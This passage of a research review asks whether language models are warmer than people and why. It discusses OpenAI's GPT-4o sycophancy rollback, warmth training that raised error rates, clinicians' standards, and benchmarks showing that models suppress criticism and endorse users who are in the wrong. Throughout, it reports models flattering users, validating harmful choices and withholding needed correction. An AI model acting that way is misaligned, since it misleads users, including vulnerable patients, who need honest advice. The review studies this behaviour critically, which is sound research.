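OpenAI has described a case in which rewards of this kind went wrong. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company called the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

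OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on May 2. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' feedback can favour more agreeable replies, and that this probably made the problem worse.

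OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the model because of the positive results from users. A company that uses the same kind of approval to train and test a model may miss the harm the model causes by seeking approval.

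This is direct testimony about the rewards behind a widely used product, but it isn't an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Several things changed at once, and in neither statement did OpenAI compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the thumbs-up signal.

The failure also only partly matches positive-affect drift. OpenAI said the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Agreeing with an angry person can produce angry text, which a sentiment classifier would rate as negative. The update is therefore better evidence that user approval can reward agreement than that it makes wording more positive.

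OpenAI fixed the immediate problem by returning to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which it described as more balanced. That version had also been trained on human preferences, so how agreeable such training makes a model depends on how developers weigh the different rewards.

### Before and after later training

Comparing a base model with its finished version can show what later training changed. Researchers have done this for several features of writing other than warmth, and the changes often differ between companies.

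Researchers had the base and finished versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B write ten essays and counted the em dashes, which many readers associate with AI text. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the base version used 0.49 per 1,000 words and the finished version none, while an OpenAI model used 14.03. The Llama figure comes from only four dashes, and the comparison lacks a base version of the OpenAI model. Still, it suggests that one company's training can remove a habit that another's leaves in place or strengthens.

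Models also differ in their social judgments. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), later training made Llama, and to a smaller extent Qwen, more willing to put a person's preferences ahead of cultural norms, while it moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward following the norms. If companies' training also differs in how much it rewards warmth, that could explain why Gemini often consoled frightened aneurysm patients and GPT-5.4 almost never did. These differences also mean that models may not share a single habit that needs explaining.

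Some evidence suggests that later training makes style more uniform. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models with human writing on several dimensions of style and found that a base version of Llama 3.1 matched it most closely overall. Some of the texts written by a version of GPT-3.5 with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had nearly the same style scores even though the human originals varied. A model that tended to use the same tone everywhere would produce this kind of pattern, but the study did not measure warmth.

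An older study shows how different a model without preference training could sound. In *An Evaluation of Generative Pre-Training Model-Based Therapy Chatbot for Caregivers*, Wang, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, one as released and one they had trained further on transcripts of 179 therapy sessions with people caring for relatives with dementia. Both versions replied to remarks that caregivers had made in other sessions.

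The original GPT-2 and the retrained version were both more negative than the therapists. On a score for words expressing joy, the therapists averaged 2.82, the original GPT-2 0.44 and the retrained version 0.59. For positive adjectives, the scores were 1.72, −0.07 and 0.32, in the same order. After one caregiver described settling a family argument, the therapist called it "so great" and "so healthy", while the original GPT-2 called it "so terrible".

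GPT-2's negativity fits the view that the warmth of current models comes from later training, since GPT-2 should have been warmer than the therapists if pretraining alone had that effect. But the comparison heavily favoured the therapists. The researchers had selected exchanges in which the therapist used words such as "good" or "nice", so any writer who wasn't trying to encourage the caregiver would have looked negative beside them.

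GPT-2's replies also often made no sense. The original version produced no English words in 5.8% of its replies, and the retrained version in 40.6%. The researchers removed these exchanges before measuring sentiment, but many of the remaining replies were incoherent. Later models differ from GPT-2 in size, training text and basic competence as well as in preference training, so any of these could have contributed to the change in tone.

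The retrained version, which scored slightly higher for joy and positive adjectives, had learned from therapists' transcripts without anyone rating its replies. A model's warmth may therefore also come partly from imitating therapists' positive language, which is closer to copying a professional norm than to a habit created by raters.

### Training a model to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to write more warmly. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT, covering factual, creative and technical requests as well as advice. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping its exact meaning, then trained the five models to write like the warmer replies.

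Human raters confirmed that the models became warmer, but the models also became less accurate. The table shows the average increase in wrong answers on four sets of questions.

| Questions | Increase in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Across all the questions, after adjusting for model and task, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above all four averages in the table. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. For example, a warmth-trained model might comfort a sad user and then agree with their claim that the Earth is flat.

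Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any extra training would have caused the same increase in errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the overall effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Most of the warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable.

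Warmth training affected answers to trivia as well as medical questions, which is the most useful result for the view that models are warmer everywhere. It shows that a change in tone can extend to subjects where comfort is irrelevant, and that stance can change along with tone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this connection from people, who often soften the truth to protect a relationship, or from raters who reward warmth over correctness. They didn't test either explanation.

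The experiment doesn't show that training a model to be warm on one subject makes it warm on others. The researchers deliberately used equal numbers of several kinds of request, so the models had warm examples of nearly everything. A model that learned warmth only from conversations about illness might be warm only in those conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained the models to imitate rewritten replies rather than to please raters. Their results show what can happen when developers make a model warmer, but not that preference training made today's models warm.

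Instructing some of the models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect, so the loss of accuracy doesn't depend entirely on one training method. Ibrahim and colleagues consider their method conservative, because they trained on varied conversations rather than the more intimate, emotional ones that real applications may rely on. But they acknowledge that commercial systems may use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining personal disclosure, emotion and a factual question may be fairly rare in practice. Extra warmth in a deployed model is therefore a reason to check its accuracy, but doesn't prove that its accuracy has fallen.

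### One habit or several

Even if models were more positive than people in every kind of writing, the causes could differ. An essay may contain more emotional words because the model uses more adjectives per sentence. A peer review may be generous because the reviewer who asked a model to write it was inattentive. A reply to a patient may be caring because the model was trained on a lot of advice about bedside manner. Finding the same pattern in more genres wouldn't show that it has a single cause.

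The results also differ in direction, so they are hard to describe as one habit. Models added both positive and negative words to the students' essays, made many arguments slightly less positive, answered climate posts neutrally and consoled patients.

Someone who thinks models are warmer everywhere could reply that the same training shapes everything a model writes, and that one tendency can look different in different kinds of text. A model that learned to avoid upsetting people might calm an angry discussion, soften a review and comfort a patient. This explanation is plausible, and simpler than a separate one for each case. But it makes the view hard to disprove, because neutral, positive and caring text would all count as evidence for it. It also doesn't explain why the revised essays contained more negative words.

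The clinical comparisons rule out the simplest version, that a model is equally warm whatever the subject. With the same formal instructions, GPT-5 wrote mostly approving answers to general medical questions and mostly caring ones to individual patients. A more defensible version is that models adapt to the setting but start from a warmer default than people do. This fits the gradual return of warmth in the cold models, which happened even in conversations about entertainment. However, Reani and colleagues compared the models only with themselves, so we can't tell from their results whether the default is warmer than a person's. If this version is right, even a reply about a tax form should be somewhat more caring than a person's, but the studies of essays, reviews and climate posts didn't measure that.

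## The case that models follow norms clinicians endorse

A model that sounds warmer than most clinicians may still be doing what clinicians recommend. A busy doctor may leave out the expressions of concern recommended in professional guidance, but models aren't under the same time pressure and could follow the guidance more closely.

On this view, models should show the qualities that clinicians approve of and avoid the faults they warn against, including too much comfort. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) examined these qualities and faults in two small models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Both are open, so researchers can inspect and alter their internal workings.

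### A psychologist's verdict on two models

Zeng and colleagues drew 17 traits from the literature on psychotherapy. The traits include good qualities, such as empathy, and faults, such as premature reassurance and excessive validation. Premature reassurance means soothing people before reflecting their feelings or learning what is wrong. Excessive validation means affirming someone's feelings, interpretations and choices so fully that it leaves no room for nuance or gentle challenge. For each trait, the researchers prepared 40 questions that might bring it out. In one question for excessive validation, a person wanted to cut off a friend for cancelling plans again and asked whether that was right.

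They then built a persona vector for each trait. As a model writes, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers instructed the model to show the trait, averaged the activations at one layer over its replies, and did the same for replies written under the opposite instruction. The persona vector is the difference:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

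Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes should push its reply toward the trait. Zeng and colleagues tried multiples from 0, which is no push, to 2.5. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the scores sorted the traits into three groups:

- A natural trait scores at least 70 with no push, and the strongest push adds no more than 10 points. We call these traits defaults.
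- A steerable trait scores below 70 with no push, but the strongest push adds at least 10 points.
- An intractable trait scores below 70 and barely responds to the push, or the model refuses to produce examples of it.

A board-certified psychologist who had not seen these results judged which of the 17 traits were desirable in a clinician.

| Psychologist's judgment | Traits | Default in both models? |
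|---|---|---|
| Desirable | Empathy; staying steady with someone in distress; noticing strain in the relationship; owning mistakes; admitting uncertainty; trustworthiness | Yes, all six |
| Desirable in moderation | Exploratory stance (open questions and working out the meaning together) | No |
| Undesirable | Premature reassurance; excessive validation; directive stance; over-identifying with the client; over-intimacy; over-pathologizing; leading the client; over-referral; rigid use of protocols; overconfident interpretation | No, none of the ten |

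Zeng and colleagues count this as a match on 16 of 17 traits, with exploratory stance as the exception. If the six defaults were picked at random from the 17 traits, all six would be among the seven desirable ones only about once in 1,800 draws (our calculation). Excessive validation and premature reassurance, the two faults that most resemble positive-affect drift, were not defaults in either model.

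The paper's text describes eleven traits as steerable (the ten undesirable traits and exploratory stance), but its summary table lists ten steerable traits and one intractable trait for each model. One of the undesirable traits was probably intractable in each model. Whether steerable or intractable, that trait was not a default, so the count of 16 is unaffected.

### How far the match can be trusted

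The persona vectors matter less to this result than they seem to, because whether a trait counts as a default depends mostly on how the judge scored ordinary replies. Those replies were produced without pushing the model along any vector. Zeng and colleagues predicted their labels for all 53 traits in the wider study from ordinary replies alone and got about nine in ten right. The finding is therefore close to a conventional one, in which an automatic judge read the models' replies and found them empathetic, humble and not excessively validating.

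That judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under test. It might have favoured its own replies, but this can't explain why Qwen3-8B produced nearly the same results. The two models may share a standard for a good reply, which could explain both sets of results. The researchers compared the judge with another model, GPT-4.1-mini, but only on evil, hallucination and sycophancy, so they didn't check its scores for any of the clinician traits.

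The wording of the traits may also have helped produce the match. The paper's appendix lists the six defaults as "desirable interactional norms", and their definitions describe good behaviour. The definition of excessive validation includes the possibility of reinforcing harmful decisions. A judge could easily score a polite, fluent reply high on the defaults and low on excessive validation, even if the reply was somewhat too agreeable.

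A trait can also be present without counting as a default. A model that averaged 60 out of 100 for excessive validation, for example, would fall below the cutoff of 70. Excessive validation was also easy to bring out in gpt-oss-20b, where the strongest push raised it by about 35 points on average, one of the five largest gains among the traits tested. Neither model was directive by default, yet models gave more advice than therapists in the comparisons described earlier. The conflict could be due to differences in the models and questions, or the cutoff could be hiding a moderate tendency to be directive.

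Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that one psychologist made the desirability judgments, and another might have divided the traits differently. The study also tested only single questions. In one prompt for owning mistakes, the user complains that "that response felt judgmental", although the model had not yet responded. A therapist has to notice and repair strain over a whole conversation, and a suitable apology to one message is weak evidence of those skills. Larger commercial models could do better or worse.

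Even a perfect match with clinicians would not show that the models had learned anything specific to clinical work, because a model that treats everybody with the same kindness could satisfy the psychologist. Both models were also patient, gentle and respectful by default when answering questions from imaginary schoolchildren, which the researchers attributed to an overlap with ordinary helpful-assistant behaviour.

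### Why raters prefer the models

Studies of empathy have had many more people judge models' replies. The best known, the large study mentioned earlier, is by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023). They took 195 questions from a Reddit forum where physicians answer the public and had ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answer the same questions. Raters found the chatbot's replies empathetic about ten times as often as the physicians'. According to Richter and colleagues, the raters were licensed clinicians who didn't know who had written each reply, and they preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of evaluations. The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words, and the physicians' averaged 52.

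Later studies mostly agree. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found that at least one model was rated more empathetic than the professionals in 13 of 15 studies. Their pooled difference was 0.87 standard deviations, slightly below the 1.02 in the review by Richter and colleagues. By our count, the two reviews share six studies, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both mainly cover studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

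Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, reused 65 questions from the Ayers study to find out what raters were responding to. The 1,454 members of the public they recruited again rated the chatbot's replies as more empathetic (3.25 against 2.60 out of 5). Separately, trained assistants who didn't know the source of the replies coded each one for specific features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present).

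| Feature of the reply | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 |
| Personalized, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 |

These figures fit the norm explanation fairly well. The widest gap is in how hurried the reply seems, and the next widest are in features that the guidance recommends, such as listening and collaboration. The gaps are much smaller for reassurance and praise, which the guidance recommends more cautiously. A model that only offered comfort would probably have shown the opposite pattern.

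But hurry doesn't fully explain why clinicians' replies are short. *WHBench* (2026), a test of models on women's health, used reference answers written by doctors and nurses. These averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for typical model answers. The experts chose to be brief even when they were writing a standard for others to meet, not answering patients under time pressure. Some of the extra length in models' replies may therefore overshoot the norm rather than bring them closer to it.

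The physicians in these comparisons may also be unrepresentative of their profession. Ruben and colleagues warn that anonymous volunteers answering strangers on Reddit probably don't write as they would to their own patients. Only two of the 15 studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed used replies that clinicians wrote to their own patients with access to the records, and their results conflict. In one, raters found GPT-4 more empathetic than primary care staff by about half a standard deviation, while in the other, raters found dermatologists more empathetic than GPT-3.5 by about one standard deviation.

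### Why a high rating doesn't mean a reply meets the norm

Most of these studies asked raters a single question, such as "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" Fourteen of the 15 in the review by Howcroft and colleagues used no validated scale. Friendliness is only part of what the guidance recommends. A reply that offered sympathy but never checked what the patient had understood could get the highest score.

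The raters were also onlookers, not the people who had asked for help. Their scores depended on things other than how well a reply handled the patient, including its length and who they thought had written it. In a small study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored higher for empathy than the clinicians' replies, but its brief replies did not differ significantly from the clinicians'. In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.65 for empathy when participants thought a physician had written them and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had, although the label doesn't change whether a reply follows a norm for good replies.

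Patients' ratings can also fail to distinguish sound answers from harmful ones. Richter and colleagues describe a study in which 64 patients and a group of physicians assessed answers from GPT-4 and from medical experts. The physicians judged a few of GPT-4's answers potentially harmful, but the patients rated those answers highly too. GPT-4 gave fewer harmful answers than the experts did, so this is not evidence that the model was worse.

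The usual format, which compares single replies, also leaves out much of the norm. Ruben and colleagues excluded replies that asked for more information because those replies implied that the conversation had continued. That was sensible for this format, but it removed a behaviour that clinicians value. In another study in the review by Richter and colleagues, raters found ChatGPT and gastroenterologists almost equally empathetic overall (3.98 and 3.95 out of 5), but found ChatGPT less empathetic than the doctors in excerpts from consultations with several turns.

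A better measure would specify what each reply should contain, as OpenAI's HealthBench test does with lists of criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that physicians made 60,896 judgments of whether model replies met HealthBench's 34 shared criteria. The paper applied such lists to Google's AI-written search summaries, and about 30% of the criteria it used described content to avoid (our calculation). An empathy scale has no such criteria, so a pleasant reply can score well despite its faults.

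### What physicians keep from a draft

Physicians reveal more about their standards when they must send a model's words under their own name. In some American health systems, a model drafts replies to patients' online portal messages, and the physician can edit the draft or write a new reply. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, studied 122 primary care physicians at one such system, of whom 52 volunteered to receive drafts. With drafts available, replies became about 18% longer, and physicians spent about 22% more time reading and did not save significant time replying.

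The volunteers disagreed about the tone. Some disliked drafts that were "overly nice", and one called them "too nice and wordy". Another liked the "empathic tone" and felt better sending it. One physician valued the added empathy because it came "without me taking time to type it all out". This physician, who wanted to write more warmly but lacked the time, came close to stating the norm explanation.

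Tai-Seale and colleagues give examples of the physicians' edits. In one, the draft opened by welcoming the news that a patient's knee had improved, then mentioned a possible X-ray or physical therapy for a sore elbow. The physician kept that opening but wrote that X-rays were unlikely to show much without an acute injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

In another case, a patient who was losing weight on a prescription drug had found a pharmacy with a particular dose in stock. The draft offered to prescribe that dose and recommended an appointment to discuss it. The physician kept the greeting, the pleasure at the weight loss and the good wishes for a trip to Thailand, but removed the offer. Instead, the physician expressed worry about the strength of the dose and asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects.

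In both cases the clinician accepted the warmth but not the substance. These are a few chosen examples, though, and leaving a friendly sentence in place takes no effort, so keeping it is weaker evidence of approval than writing it would be. Clinicians can also add warmth that a draft lacks. In one example from *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of Dutch clinicians, the draft only stated how long norovirus stays in the stool, and the clinician added sympathy for the stomach flu and a "Get well soon!"

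Most drafts never reach patients in close to their original form. The Dutch clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but only about a quarter of all the replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text (our calculation). *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports average use of no more than 20% in three American pilots. In one of these, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of drafted replies and also found that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts.

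Tone is only one reason for the low use, as clinicians also complained of errors, irrelevant content and needless advice to book an appointment. But one study in the review by Hu and colleagues suggests that clinicians might not want to adopt a model's tone. It compared replies to men with prostate cancer written by a care team and by a version of GPT-4 with access to the patients' records. The model's replies were more positive and more general, while the clinicians' replies varied more and were more balanced in sentiment. The reviewers gave the model slightly higher scores for empathy, though, so the difference in tone could count for or against it.

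### Clinicians' part in shaping ChatGPT

Models could also follow clinical norms because clinicians helped define how they should reply. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to an update of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. Each did one or more tasks, such as writing ideal replies, rating the safety of the model's replies or advising on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, reviewed them with outside experts and trained the model to follow them. OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained the model on the clinicians' ideal replies.

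In other posts, OpenAI says that mental health experts helped it decide how long ChatGPT should keep considering earlier signs of risk, and describes new tests that simulate long mental health conversations. Clinicians' influence therefore goes beyond tone, at least in conversations about serious distress. None of this shows that clinicians shaped how ChatGPT answers a routine question about blood pressure.

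OpenAI's sample replies are warm, but they also correct false beliefs. When a user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the model acknowledges the fear and states that no aircraft or outside force can do this. It suggests ways to calm down, recommends talking to a professional or someone trusted, and ends by asking which part feels most frightening. This is close to what the guidance asks for. However, OpenAI chose the example and presents the reply as behavior it taught the model.

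The scores before the update give a rough idea of how much teaching was needed. The table shows how often replies in deliberately difficult conversations met OpenAI's standard, according to its automated tests.

| Subject of the conversations | GPT-5 before the update | GPT-5 after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |

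The earlier GPT-5 did best where the main task is to show concern and direct people to help, and worst where a good reply often has to avoid affirming what the person believes. This ordering is only suggestive, because the three sets of conversations may differ in difficulty. But the model was presumably pretrained on plenty of clinical guidance, and that was not enough for it to meet the standard reliably.

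Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o, so the evidence of improvement doesn't come from automated tests alone. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses, so a model can come closer to the norm overall while many individual replies remain open to dispute.

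### The unpleasant parts of the norm

The main objection to the norm explanation is that the guidance covers more than warmth. Clinicians are also expected to question and correct, so models that had learned all of the guidance should do both about as readily as they console.

The evidence on questions mostly supports the objection. Zeng and colleagues found a mismatch on only one trait, exploratory stance, which consists largely of asking open questions. Therapists usually asked more questions than models did in the comparisons described earlier, and the physician who rewrote the draft about the weight-loss prescription added a question the model had left out. Because these findings come from different models, tasks and kinds of clinician, a quirk of any one study is unlikely to explain them.

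A defender could answer that the psychologist wanted exploration only in moderation, and that a model replying to a single message has little reason to ask for details it may never get. Instructions can also make some models ask more, as researchers found with GPT-4. But therapists ask without being told to, so a model that needs the instruction can ask questions but hasn't learned when a clinician would ask them.

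It is harder to judge from this evidence whether models challenge mistaken beliefs, because neither the 17 traits nor the usual empathy scales measure this directly. This matters to the norm explanation because a model that had learned only the parts of the guidance that people enjoy could score as well on an empathy scale as one that had learned all of it.

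## Whether models withhold correction that is called for

Models that rarely express disapproval are at fault only if some of their replies called for it. One patient might plan to stop sertraline this weekend after six weeks, while another is coming off it slowly after two years with a doctor's agreement. A model that supports both plans responds well to the second patient but fails to correct the first. If most patients resembled the second, the model's replies would look sound on average even though it never corrected anyone.

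The explanations make different predictions about the first patient. A model that follows the clinical norm should tell this patient, however kindly, not to stop yet. If models are pleasant out of general habit, the objection should be missing or too weak to notice. If the gap comes from measurement, a person reading the reply should find an objection that the classifier missed. Researchers therefore need cases where they know beforehand that the user should hear something unwelcome and, for signal detection measures, comparable cases where the user should not.

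### Where the crowd would have disagreed

The largest studies described here take such cases from Reddit rather than clinics. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier for social sycophancy. They define this as excessive protection of a user's "face", the self-image a person wants to keep in front of others. A model can protect face by affirming the user or by not challenging them.

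Their material includes 3,027 general requests for advice and 2,000 posts from AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. In all 2,000 posts, readers had blamed the writer. GPT-4o checked each reply for three features: whether it validated the user's emotions or perspective, whether it hedged instead of giving clear guidance (indirectness), and whether it accepted the user's account of the problem without questioning it (accepted framing). A model's score for each feature is a simple difference:

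score = share of the model's replies with the feature − share of people's replies with it

| Feature | Models, general advice | People, general advice | Models minus people, writer at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% | +50 points |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% | +63 points on general advice, +57 here |
| Accepted framing | 88% | 60% | +34 points |

The fourth measure, moral endorsement, uses 1,591 pairs of stories. One story in each pair is a post whose writer the forum had cleared, and the other is GPT-4o's retelling from the opposing side. The model labels each narrator as in the wrong or not. On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs, ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B. Tossing a coin for each story would clear both in 25% of pairs (our calculation), so the higher scores show a bias toward whoever is telling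 the story.

Moral endorsement is the most useful of the four measures for this question because it doesn't depend on how warm a reply should be. It is still imperfect, because a model that thinks neither party did wrong has to clear both of blame, and because GPT-4o may have made some wrongdoers seem more sympathetic when retelling events.

The human baseline consists of non-clinical replies, which for the forum posts are top-voted comments. One that the paper quotes begins "YTA big time here", where "YTA" is the forum's abbreviation for a verdict that the poster is in the wrong. A counsellor who followed the guidance described earlier would presumably validate more often than these commenters and criticise less bluntly. The norm explanation therefore predicts some of the 50-point gap in validation. Accepted framing and moral endorsement are harder to reconcile with that guidance, but a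 Reddit vote is not an expert panel's judgment that a correction was warranted.

Cheng and colleagues also looked for these features in data that developers use for preference training. For 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the replies that raters preferred contained validation, compared with 33% of the replies they rejected. The preferred replies were also slightly more often indirect (58% against 54%), but they did not accept the user's framing more often. Training can magnify a mild preference like the one for validation, but raters' choices give no similar reason to expect models to accept doubtful premises.

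Accepted framing is also the hardest feature to measure. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) applied the ELEPHANT measures to relationship advice from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. For some groups of prompts, the automated measure and the human raters differed by at least 50 percentage points on how often the models accepted the user's framing. The study still found that both models accepted users' premises and endorsed their position more often after the follow-up question "Are you sure?", though endorsement rose less for Gemini.

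Newer models still do much of this, and the amount depends on how people access them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four models the same Reddit conflicts through both their public chat apps and the programming interfaces that developers and most researchers use. The table pools all four ELEPHANT measures.

| Model | Chat app | Programming interface |
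|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

DeepSeek cleared both sides of a conflict in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface but in 43.0% through the app. Klem and Peters suspect that companies' hidden instructions make most of the apps more agreeable, but they couldn't test this with their study design. They collected no human replies, so they couldn't measure how far current models differ from people. Based on their figures, studies that use programming interfaces may overestimate how often ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini challenge the public.

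### Absent judgment and suppressed judgment

A model that doesn't tell users they were wrong may be unable to recognise the wrong, or it may point it out only when someone else is responsible. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, tested these two explanations on seven models using 200 AmITheAsshole posts. They first asked each model to comment on the actions of "the narrator", using five differently worded prompts and taking the majority verdict. They then sent the same post as if the user had written it, with no instruction. GPT-4.1 labelled whether each reply implied that the writer had acted wrongly, regardless of the reply's tone.

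In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been a jerk in college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors to convict. The model called this conduct highly unethical and a severe breach of duty when asked about the juror, but when replying to the juror directly, it suggested only that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

The table gives three models' results. We calculated the counts from the published percentages.

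| Model | Posts where the model judged the narrator wrong | Judgment missing from the reply to the user | Judgment appearing only in the reply to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 188 of 200 | 52 of 188 (27.7%) | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-5 | 143 of 200 | 58 of 143 (40.6%) | 2 of 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 175 of 200 | 81 of 175 (46.3%) | 1 of 25 |

Random variation between replies would have produced changes in both directions, but almost all the changes went one way, so suppression is common in all three models. Absence matters too, since a user of Qwen 2.5 7B might hear no criticism because the model found nothing to criticize. Qwen judged the narrator wrong in only 58% of the posts, compared with 94% for Claude.

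The two conditions differ in their instructions as well as in whom the model addresses. The model was told to evaluate something only in the first condition, so it may have left out some judgments in the second because it wasn't asked for them. That explanation is less convincing for these posts than it would be for someone venting about a bad day, because people on this forum usually want a verdict.

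The study also has no human comparison. A therapist may discuss a client's behaviour more frankly with a supervisor than with the client, and good practice may require that, but it doesn't allow the therapist to leave out a necessary correction. The labels record stance rather than tone, so a gentle "I think you should have told the judge" should still count as a judgment that the juror was wrong.

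Li and colleagues next gave the models a note about the user's recent mood, which was unrelated to the conflict. On average, the note increased the share of withheld judgments by 12.9 percentage points when the user was lonely, 10.3 when distressed and 7.8 when joyful. These results suggest that models withhold judgment more often when any emotion is mentioned, and more often still when the user seems vulnerable.

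Gemini 2.5 Flash changed most, by 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion. Claude and Llama changed least, but Claude's result depended on where the information appeared. When users described their distress in an earlier message, rather than researchers describing it in the background instructions, Claude withheld 16 points more of its critical judgments.

When responding to opinions, the models more often avoided taking a position than switched to agreement. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. Models that had disagreed with an opinion in their independent evaluation almost never endorsed it to the user. But when the user was angry, the rate at which GPT-4o moved from disagreement to taking no position, which Li and colleagues call evasive sycophancy, rose by 63.2 percentage points. GPT-4o had disagreed with only about 38 of the posts,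 so this is a change in about 24 replies (our calculation).

A clinician might also respond to distress first and return to the disagreement later, as the SPIKES protocol recommends for breaking bad news. A study of single replies can't show whether a missing correction was postponed or abandoned.

### Warmth without giving way

Ten-turn conversations come closer to showing whether a model keeps to its correction. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who repeat a request, cite their own experience or push back. A second model scored the assistant for sycophancy and, separately, for failing to acknowledge what the user had shared. In their running example, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant says that the missed deadline doesn't prove intent, and the team lead replies, "I need you to take my side."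 The assistant is sycophantic if it then agrees that the colleague did it on purpose, but not if it sympathises with the team lead's frustration.

Pulipaka and colleagues use separate scores because they think ELEPHANT treats warmth itself as a fault. To test this, they had GPT-5.6-Luna write two replies to each of 50 ELEPHANT prompts. Both replies opened with the same sympathetic sentence and gave the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion the facts supported and the other sided with the user regardless. ELEPHANT's validation measure and the FIGS judge each flagged 96% of the flattering replies, but ELEPHANT's measure also flagged all of the sound ones, while the FIGS judge flagged none of them.

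The accepted framing measure did better in this experiment, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones. But when Luna answered the same 50 prompts in six styles, it flagged 70% of the warm, sound replies. The same kind of reply to the same questions can therefore look independent or compliant depending on how the model writes it.

The researchers also told Luna to answer 200 prompts using only commands, without sympathy, and to challenge the user's premise wherever possible. When one person feared that new coworkers would ignore them because of their looks, Luna's reply began, "Stop treating your appearance as the main explanation". ELEPHANT found validation in only 2.5% of these cold replies and acceptance of the user's framing in 19%. The FIGS judge marked 6.5% as sycophantic, but marked 56.5% as failing to acknowledge the person properly.

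The criticism of ELEPHANT's validation measure is sound, but Pulipaka and colleagues overstate it when they describe the cold replies as close to the best possible score. ELEPHANT subtracts the human rate from the model's, and the best score is zero. People validated in 22% of their replies to general requests for advice, so a model that almost never did so would score about −20 points on those requests (our calculation). The experiments also didn't examine the measure of moral endorsement, which doesn't count warmth, so the criticism doesn't affect the finding that models often tell both sides of a conflict that they are not at fault.

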